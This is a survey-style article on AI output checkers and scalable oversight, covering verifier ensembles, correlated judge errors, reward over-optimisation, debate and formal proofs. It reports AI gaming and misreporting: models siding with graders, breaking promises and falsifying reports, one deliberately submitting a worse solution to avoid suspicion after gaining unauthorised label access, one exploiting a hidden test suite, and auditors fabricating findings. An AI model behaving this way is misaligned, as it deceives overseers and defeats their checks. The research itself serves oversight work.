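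*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) applies this idea in Weaver, a system that combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges. Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate checkers, and estimates their accuracy mostly without labels, from how often each pair agrees. Two accurate, independent checkers must agree often, whereas one that guesses agrees with the others only by chance. Weaver also needs the overall share of correct answers, which it estimates from labels for 1% of the test questions.

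Llama 3.3 70B, an open model without reasoning training, answered each question 100 times. The averages below cover four sets of questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge, two of which are shown.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Highest average score from ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
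| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed 82% of the gap between the first answer and full coverage, while choosing the most common answer closed only 16%. Weaver also slightly outperformed o3-mini, a reasoning model that averaged 86.7% with one answer per question. An unweighted average of ten reward models was hardly better than the first answer, so the weights matter a great deal.

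Adding more checkers helped less and less, because they tend to make the same mistakes on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble on a set of competition problems where few candidates were correct, as the filtering rule would predict.

Weaver's advantage may not carry over to other settings. Iyengar used Weaver's published scores to choose among answers by an older Llama model. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judges. But on a larger set of GPQA questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than an answer selected using a single judge's verdict.

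Running 33 checkers on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the computation spent on checking by 99.97%. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a single judge gets better at choosing among an agent's attempts at long tasks when it scores on a finer scale, repeats its evaluation and assesses separate criteria.

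### Checking unfinished outputs

The methods so far check only complete outputs. A *process verifier* judges whether an unfinished output can still become valid, so the system can drop a bad start before spending more computation on it.

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated how much checking partial outputs can reduce the number of calls to the generator. Suppose that a valid output consists of D zeros and that the generator picks each digit at random from 0 and 1. If the system checks only complete outputs, it needs 2^D attempts on average, each of which takes D calls. With a perfect process verifier, it can check each digit as it is generated and redraw the wrong ones, which takes an average of two calls per digit. For D = 20, this reduces the average total from about 21 million calls to 40.

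More generally, if the generator can produce any string, a perfect process verifier can be used to build a valid output of length D, and the number of checks needed is at most D times the number of possible fragments. However, such a verifier may be very hard to obtain. In one of Botta and colleagues' examples, the task is to choose items whose weights add up to an exact total. Checking a complete choice only requires adding the weights, but finding a valid one is NP-hard. A perfect process verifier would have to determine whether the remaining items can still make up the total, which is as hard as the original problem.

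Botta and colleagues also proved that some tasks require a number of generator calls that grows exponentially with D. In their example, the output must have an even number of ones, but the generator gives it an odd number unless the preceding digits match a secret sequence. They present this as a difficulty of working without a process verifier, but their kind of verifier wouldn't help here. Every unfinished string could still end up with an even number of ones, so the verifier would accept all of them. A useful verifier would have to account for which endings the generator can actually produce.

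The small mistakes that real process verifiers make can add up over a long output. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) has a model list the premises needed to solve a problem, check each one, and reason only from those that pass. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported premises and its mistakes are independent, it accepts at least one of ten such premises 40% of the time. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of sound premises, a solution that needs ten of them loses at least one 40% of the time.

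*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) studies this problem for verifiers that estimate how promising an unfinished output is. In one example, outputs are strings of the letters a, b and c, and are valid if they contain no c. The verifier overrates strings that end in a by a small fraction ε. The outputs are all still valid, but they contain too many a's, and this distortion grows in proportion to ε times the square root of the length until it is nearly complete. In another example, the verifier recognises a good letter one step too late, so a generator that only moves forward gets no benefit from it.

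Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called VGB. At each step, the generator either adds a fragment or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the verifier's estimates, so it can still undo a bad choice that the verifier detects late. They proved that VGB approaches the correct distribution over valid outputs if the estimates for unfinished outputs are always within a constant factor of the truth and the check of the finished output is exact. The number of steps needed grows roughly with the cube of the output's length, instead of exponentially.

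If the estimates are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker and the number of steps grows with at least the fifth power of the output's length. In experiments with small models generating short bracket sequences and Python test cases, VGB combined accuracy and variety better than simpler methods, or came closer to the intended distribution, but it usually needed more computation.

### How rare false acceptances must be

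Suppose at most a share e of the accepted outputs may be wrong. Rearranging the filtering rule gives the highest false acceptance rate that meets this target:

f ≤ t × p/(1 − p) × e/(1 − e)

To use this formula, a developer must measure p, t and f for the generator that the system will use. If the system resamples, the target has to hold separately for easy and hard questions, because hard questions account for a larger share of the accepted errors than they would with one attempt per question.

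The table assumes a true acceptance rate of 90%. The last column shows how many of the generator's errors the checker would have to reject in a test, without accepting any, to establish the required rate with 95% confidence.

| Valid outputs before filtering | Errors allowed among accepted outputs | Highest false acceptance rate | Errors needed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.9% | about 30 |
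| 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | about 5,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009% | about 330,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | about 34,000 |

A good generator can thus meet a moderate error target with a mediocre checker. When failures are rare, testing the checker becomes the obstacle. If a generator is right 99% of the time, collecting 34,000 of its errors requires labelling about 3.4 million outputs. Planting errors would take much less labelling, but a checker may catch planted errors more easily than the generator's own.

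## Whether checking survives shared errors and training against the checker

The acceptance rates that developers measure for a checker often stop applying when they later rely on them. Two checks used together may make the same mistakes. And a generator trained or selected with a checker makes different errors from those used to test the checker.

### Two checks that make the same mistakes

In the previous section's example, 40% of a generator's outputs are valid, and two checks each accept 90% of the valid outputs and 20% of the errors. Keeping only what one check accepts raises the valid share to 75%. Keeping only what both accept raises it to 93% if the checks err independently, but leaves it at 75% if they err on the same items.

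Most real pairs fall in between. Let r be the correlation between the two verdicts, taken separately among valid outputs and among errors. Both checks then accept a share t² + r · t(1 − t) of the valid outputs and f² + r · f(1 − f) of the errors.

| Correlation r | Valid outputs both accept | Errors both accept | Valid share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 4% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 8% | 87% |
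| 0.5 | 86% | 12% | 83% |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 75% |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than half of the second check's benefit is gone.

Adding checks can do harm if they share a blind spot. Suppose 10% of the errors pass every check, and the checks otherwise err independently, with the same acceptance rates as before. Each new check still rejects a tenth of the remaining valid outputs, but soon it can catch almost none of the remaining errors. The valid share of accepted outputs is 83% with two checks, 80% with five and 70% with ten, which is lower than with one.

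### How alike models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap between models on multiple-choice questions. Their measure, CAPA, is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each draws from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models are each right on half of a set of four-option questions. By chance they would pick the same option a third of the time (25% both right, 8% both picking the same wrong option). If they agree two thirds of the time, CAPA is 0.5. Unlike error consistency, an older measure, CAPA does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

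Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. The more a model resembled the judge, the more of its answers the judge marked as right, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is due to ability, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge, and tended to be higher for small judges.

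In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers as right, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. If Qwen2.5-7B was about as accurate in free text as on multiple choice, Qwen2.5-72B accepted at least half of the smaller model's wrong answers.

Earlier studies had found that judges favour their own outputs, and some leaderboards respond by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues found that judges also give higher marks to models similar to themselves, which suggests that this isn't enough. A judge can favour an answer because it shares the same false belief, even without recognising a familiar style. However, they only observed a correlation. Showing that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody knows a good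 way to do that.

They also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and also found substantially more agreement among accurate models. Agreement was also higher between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

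Such measures are hard to interpret because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and any competent model is prone to give them. Models may therefore agree because of the question rather than because they are alike. This makes little difference to someone combining checkers, since the error gets through either way. A more serious limitation is that both studies compare the models' answers instead of their verdicts, so their figures cannot be used for r in the table above. To estimate r, a developer would have to run both checks on the same valid outputs and the same errors from the intended generator, and count how often the two checks agree.

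### What optimisation does to the remaining errors

Suppose a single check with the same acceptance rates is used as the reward in training, and that each update doubles the probability of accepted outputs relative to rejected ones and changes nothing else.

| Updates | Errors among all outputs | Share of these errors the checker accepts | Accepted errors among all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 12% |
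| 1 | 49% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 39% | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 27% | 89% | 24% |
| 10 | 25% | 99.6% | 25% |

Training more than halves the error rate, so it is well worth doing, but the checker accepts nearly all the remaining errors. A developer who still assumed the original false acceptance rate of 20% would expect filtering to raise the valid share from 75% to 93%, the figure for two independent checks. The share would stay at 75%, because training has in effect already applied the same check.

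This calculation is optimistic because it treats all accepted outputs alike. Many checkers give a score, and if some errors score higher than any valid output, continued optimisation favours those errors. Gao and co-authors measured this effect in 2023. According to Reddy M and Karmakar's summary, optimising against a fixed reward model makes its score rise throughout, while true quality rises at first and then falls.

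Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the curve with short programs built from six arithmetic operations. A program's true quality was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. The learned checker was fitted to 1,000 labelled examples per task, and it predicted a program's quality without running it, using the program's length and counts of single operations and adjacent pairs. With one candidate, the average quality was 0.079. Choosing the best of 2,048 by running them raised it to 0.831. When the learned checker's scores determined the choice, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, even though the scores kept rising.

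In a larger set of about ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling, so over-optimisation does not always end in collapse. In another of their experiments, a language model judged real code. Instructing a second model to write deceptive programs did not inflate the judge's scores. But selecting among ordinary programs, not written to deceive, produced gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the result of running the code.

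### Models that side with their grader

None of this requires the generator to represent the checker. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated models that do. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores the model's outputs.

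This differs from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could make its code pass by hardcoding the expected test results, but refrains because it thinks a grader would notice. The model is reward-seeking and behaves as intended, at least as long as it believes a grader would notice.

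A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows whose preference the model follows. They used documents rather than a prompt, which would have been simpler, because a capable model might have disbelieved preferences stated in a prompt or recognised a test.

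They tested the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

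In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, the grader and the leadership disagreed about whether finishing the task or honesty mattered more.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
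| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. Training that taught models to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

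It is unclear how general this effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and did not find it. This was one person's course project on one model family, so it is modest evidence against assuming that the o3 result holds for training in general.

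Where the effect exists, a false acceptance rate measured last month may not predict the current rate, because the model's errors depend on what it currently believes about the checker. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

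### Why such traits spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training can strengthen a trait that the reward does not mention. Give every output a score s for the trait, and let w be the factor by which an update changes the output's probability. If an output's score stays the same, then

change in the average trait = covariance of w and s

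Evolutionary biologists know this as part of the Price equation. In the training example above, let the trait be "an error that the checker accepts", so that s is 1 for 12% of the outputs. The first update multiplies the probability of every accepted output by 1.35. The covariance is 0.12 × 1.35 − 0.12, or about 4 percentage points, which is the rise from 12% to 16%. If no output has a trait, its covariance is zero, so this kind of training cannot strengthen an error that the generator never makes.

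Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. Following suggestions that are right half the time beats guessing among four options. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The covariances closely tracked the change.

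The equation is an accounting identity, and calculating w requires the probabilities after the update. It can be used to attribute a change to selection, but not, by itself, to predict which traits will spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a developer spreads 1,000 updates evenly over 100 kinds of task. Training can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind of task in just ten of those updates, but can reinforce working out what the grader rewards in all 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it starts out very rare, and the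 variety required grows roughly as a power of the reasoning's initial rarity. Researchers could test this by training copies of one base model with equal computation, some on few kinds of task and others on many, and then applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to each copy.

### Retraining the checker on new errors

If the errors change, the developer can update the checker to match. In each round of Reddy M and Karmakar's small testbed, they sampled 512 programs, ran the 32 that the checker rated highest, and refitted the checker with the results. A fixed checker chose slightly worse programs over ten rounds, with average quality falling from 0.154 to 0.125. Refitting did better, even against an adversary that searched for overrated programs and took the refitting into account. One label for a program from the current generator was about as useful as ten labels for random programs,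 presumably because it exposed the mistakes that selection was exploiting.

In reinforcement learning with a fixed checker, the measured quality of the programs fell by 90% while the checker's scores rose. Refitting the checker using real results for a tenth of the outputs left quality six times as high as with the fixed one. These figures suggest that refitting preserved roughly 60% of what the programs could have scored, so it greatly reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. An alarm meant to warn when the checker was drifting failed its first test.

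Refitting with verdicts from a language-model judge worked less well on the same budget, which indicates that the labels must come from a more reliable source than another model. Running a short program supplies them with little effort, but for a research proposal or a claim about the long-term effects of a diet, true labels may take years. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that improving a safety monitor helps but leaves the incentive to evade it in place. An experiment could test whether refitting can keep up by continuing training long past the point where a fixed checker fails, and tracking the rate of accepted errors with labels withheld from both the generator and the checker.

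### Diverse checkers

Suppose a developer trains the 40% generator against two independent checks and rewards only what both accept. Under the same assumptions as before, the error rate falls towards 7% instead of 25%. Diverse checks therefore help a lot even under training, although both will eventually accept almost every remaining error.

The evidence for real models is encouraging but indirect. Lu and colleagues found that models gained more from a judge in another model family than from one in their own. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong model improved more on tasks where the two models were less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the models' accuracy. Neither experiment optimised a generator hard against a panel of judges.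 If capable models are increasingly making the same mistakes, a panel of the best models from different developers will be less diverse than it looks.

To test whether checking remains reliable, a developer could train a generator against several checkers and hold out one from a different model family. If the held-out checker still catches many of the errors that the others accept, a more diverse set of checkers could catch more errors. If it catches none, the developer needs ground truth to tell whether the errors are gone or all the models miss the same ones.

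### Audits kept out of training

A reserved checker is a simple form of held-out audit. It stays useful only while nobody optimises against it. A developer can do this without training on the audit's results, by retraining until a model passes. If the audit misses a hidden flaw 20% of the time and retraining never removes the flaw, a flawed model will pass after five attempts on average.

Language models that audit other models also have the problem they are meant to detect. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, rewarding the auditor either for how concerning its findings were or for finding the planted behaviour. The auditor learned to make up alarming findings, or to report conclusions it had not established.

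Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. When half of the models used in training had no planted behaviour, the auditor scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. But the people who plant a behaviour already know what it is. Rosu and Wang cite *AuditBench*, in which auditing systems already in use largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

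Reward-seeking makes this harder because a model that recognises an audit may produce whatever behaviour the audit rewards. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. The most convincing test of an audit would therefore take models whose flaws arose in ordinary training and were later confirmed in real use, and count how many of those flaws the audit had caught.

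### Checkers that are sound by construction

Training cannot exploit a checker that never accepts an error. This is why, in Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment, choosing programs by running them kept giving better results as the number of candidates grew. However, they measured quality on the same eight inputs that the checker ran, so the checker could not be wrong by their standard. A program that passes all eight may still fail on another input. The tests supplied with HumanEval accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, as the previous section described.

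The software around the check can also fail. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. A guarantee of soundness therefore applies only to the stated specification, and only if the checking system is intact. Developers can test the specification by having people compare accepted outputs with what they wanted, and test the checking system by trying to make it accept an output that breaks its own rules.

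## What follows for oversight schemes in which models check outputs

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It also reports a simple experiment in which people chatted with an unreliable model while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for research on aligning models that are smarter than people.

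In most proposed schemes, a model does part of the judging, and the supervisor wants to know the maximum number of errors that can get through. The filtering rule helps with this if the developer has measured the generator's accuracy and the checker's acceptance rates for valid and invalid outputs. These measurements must be made on the generator's current outputs, after any training against the checker. The inequality of Kalai and colleagues does not help, because it gives a minimum error rate and concerns the implied judgement.

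### Critics and AI feedback

In the simplest scheme, people show a model a question and an answer and ask what is wrong with the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried this at OpenAI with summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. A person made the final judgement and could read the text, the summary and the model's criticisms. People who had the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The gain was similar for flaws that other people had deliberately put in misleading summaries.

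Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model: generating an answer, *discriminating* (saying whether an answer has a flaw) and *critiquing* (saying what the flaw is). They trained one model on all three tasks, so if it could recognise a mistake in one task, it should also be able to use that knowledge in the others. A gap between discriminating and critiquing matters for oversight because a model may recognise a bad summary but be unable to point to anything a person can check. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, although those summaries were harder to criticise. But critiquing showed no clear trend of catching up with discriminating, which suggests that the larger models still had relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques.

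Those models are now very old, but the distinction is still useful. Unlike a bare verdict, a critique gives a person a claim they can confirm. If the critic reports nothing, the person must judge the whole output unaided, so the false acceptance rate depends on how often the critic reports nothing about a flawed output.

When developers use AI feedback in training, the model's verdict goes into the reward unchecked. The scheme works only if the judge's preferences agree with quality on the outputs that training moves towards. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a case where they do not. The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from high-quality papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements. Acting as judges, the same two models preferred the model-written sections to the experts' originals in direct comparisons. When they scored with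 a model-written rubric, the model's section won every time. A generator trained on these scores would learn to write less like the experts. Adjusting the rubrics to agree with human experts reversed the ranking, so the judges could apply better criteria once people had supplied them.

Another remedy is to make the judge name a specific error. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic reads a four-sentence biography and must name the sentence with the most clearly verifiable factual error, then state the wrong claim in at most eight words. Looking up one short claim takes far less work than checking a whole biography. But the scheme depends on how well the critic finds errors, because a flawed biography passes whenever the critic picks a claim that turns out to be true.

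Developers can also train critics directly. *Critique-RL* (2025) did this with reinforcement learning and examined 600 critiques that had helped a model turn a wrong answer into a right one. Of these, 96.2% had correctly judged the original answer to be wrong. But the sample contains only successes, so it excludes the errors the critic missed and the right answers it led the model to change. Those cases determine the two acceptance rates.

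*Critique-Coder* (2025) mixed practice at judging programs into the training of a model with 4 billion parameters. The model scored 59.0 on a coding benchmark, 2.4 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training only on critiques gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning, so practice at judging helped the model to generate but could not replace practice at generating. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) gives the judging to a separate, small critic. Every few steps, the critic checks a coding agent's work for 12 kinds of error, cites its evidence, and assesses whether the agent is still on track. It also suggests how to recover from each error in a sentence or two, but it may not propose specific code changes, so the agent still has to work out the details of the fix.

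### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. One model answers a question, a second model attacks the answer, and a person reads the exchange and decides which model is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The second model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second objects that one step relies on a library that behaves differently than the first model assumed. By the end they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and the person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

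A judge who has time to check one short proof can settle problems in NP. Irving and his co-authors proved that, with debate, a judge with the same limits can settle every problem in *PSPACE* if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and it is probably far larger than NP. Debate can reach these problems because it is a game. The first debater is right if there is an opening argument such that every objection has a reply that survives every further objection, and so on. Working out who wins may require searching an enormous number of lines of play, but the judge sees only one line and only has to assess its last position.

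Perfect play is a strong assumption. If the answer is wrong, the second debater has to find the flaw, and the person's verdict limits the error rate only to the extent that the debater can do so. Christiano argued in his exchange with Wentworth that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, but this does not cover finding the flaw in the first place.

Suppose the first debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The second debater can run a fast test showing that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. The second debater knows that one of the ten claims is false but has to guess which. If the first debater then splits the chosen range into ten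 again, the chance of guessing correctly both times is 1%. The first debater doesn't know where the factor is either. This is the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had also arisen in experiments.

An earlier solution required the first debater to write out the complete argument in a form a person could judge. For the program, that would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works, which gives up the main advantage of debate.

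### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the second debater has to do. The *prover* splits its claim into smaller claims, as before. The *estimator* only gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. At the end, a person judges one simple claim directly. The prover earns points in proportion to how far off the estimator was, but loses them if it named the wrong direction.

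In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90% probability of being true and still assign a probability near zero to all ten being true. If the prover picks a range at random and challenges the 90% as too low, it gains a little nine times out of ten and loses a lot one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. To gain on average, the prover would need information about where the factor is, which it doesn't have.

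An honest prover now has a harder task, because the estimator can defeat a good argument by assigning many of its parts a small chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ · ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of the studies found effective. The majority verdict changes only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most a 4% chance, however the mistakes are correlated. In contrast, an argument that needs all of 100 claims to be true has a ρ of 100.

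The protocol needs stability only so that honest provers can win. If an argument is unstable, the estimator can still defeat a false claim on average, using not much more computation than the prover. In checker terms, an unstable argument lowers the true acceptance rate and leaves the false acceptance rate low. The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

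The guarantee for honest provers is small, though. Their expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels into which the argument splits. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth a whole point. Training would have to detect so small a payoff difference. The estimator's errors would have to be smaller still, and the computation this requires grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. The protocol therefore suits shallow arguments with redundant evidence better than long chains in which every step matters. It also relies on the person being right about the final claim.

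### Training models to write answers that are easier to check

A developer can train the generator to write more clearly instead of adding an opponent. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes such an experiment with grade-school math problems. An honest prover earned a reward for a correct solution that convinced a small verifier, and a sneaky prover earned one for a wrong solution that convinced it. The verifier saw one solution at a time, without knowing which prover had written it, and learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

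Surprisingly, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the honest prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as its training went on. With a prover trained only to be correct, their accuracy fell. So a small model was a good enough substitute for human readers that training with it made the text clearer to them.

The sneaky prover keeps supplying new errors for the verifier to learn from, which keeps training from making the verifier less reliable. However, the method needs problems with known answers, and it made the honest prover considerably weaker than training for correctness alone would have. Leike suspects this happened because the model had to reason in the same text that the verifier read. He suggests letting it think privately before it writes the clear version, which his team had not tried.

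### Proofs that a model checks itself

A proof in ordinary mathematical language has no final answer to compare with a key, and even in problems that do have one, wrong reasoning can lead to the right answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier model to judge such proofs without a reference solution. Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

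With this reward, the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. Once its rating counted towards the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so they are not independent evidence, but its task is easier than the verifier's because it checks flaws that have already been located.

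The proof generator had the familiar weakness of being lenient with its own work. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

reward = 0.76 · (score of the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assessment) · (quality of the self-assessment)

A fatally flawed proof now earns the generator nothing if it rates the proof perfect, and 0.24 if it reports the flaws accurately. A perfect proof that it rates perfect earns 1. If we leave out scores of 0.5 and assume well-argued assessments, rating a proof perfect raises the expected reward only when the chance that it is perfect exceeds 50%, the same threshold as for the factual questions where a wrong answer lost one point.

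As the proofs became harder, scoring them by hand took too long, so the models produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the analyses that reported flaws. If enough of those analyses held up, the proof got the lowest score reported. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof got a score of 1.

Repeated checking works well for flaws that the verifier finds occasionally. If it has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in each independent attempt, 64 attempts will find it 96% of the time. If the verifier never recognises that kind of flaw, the proof passes all 64 attempts and goes into the training data labelled as perfect. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but such checks can reveal a shared blind spot only if they include enough difficult proofs.

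For the hardest competition problems, a single model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed every check, and on the others the model usually found real flaws in its own attempts. So the model judged proofs well at this level, where experts could still confirm its judgements.

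### Machine-checked proof

Nobody has to trust a model's judgement of the reasoning in a formal proof, because a program can check each step. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, every step must follow from explicit rules. If the checking program works correctly, its false acceptance rate is zero.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in August 2026. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof has 129 pages, and a reviewer had found a serious gap in its first version. The agents worked for 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a person, and wrote 13 million lines. About 7% of the lines, not counting boilerplate, were left over from early attempts in which the agents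 lost track of the project. These leftovers don't make the result less reliable, because the checker tests only whether the steps are valid.

Somebody has to judge whether the theorem at the end of the 13 million lines is the intended one, even though nobody needs to read the lines themselves. If the formal statement mistakenly allowed zero as well as positive numbers, it would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. If it contained two contradictory assumptions, it would be trivially true, and even a valid proof of it would be worthless. The judgement was easy for this theorem because a program could compare the statement with one that mathematicians had already written in Lean's main library.

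New statements have no such reference. *FormalScience* (2026) had models translate scientific statements into Lean and asked two other models whether the translations kept the meaning. The judges agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.37. One judge was much stricter, and when it accepted a translation by either of the two strongest models, the other judge also accepted it at least 89% of the time. A developer could keep only the translations that the strict judge accepts, but would lose many good ones, and even a translation that both judges accept may still be wrong.

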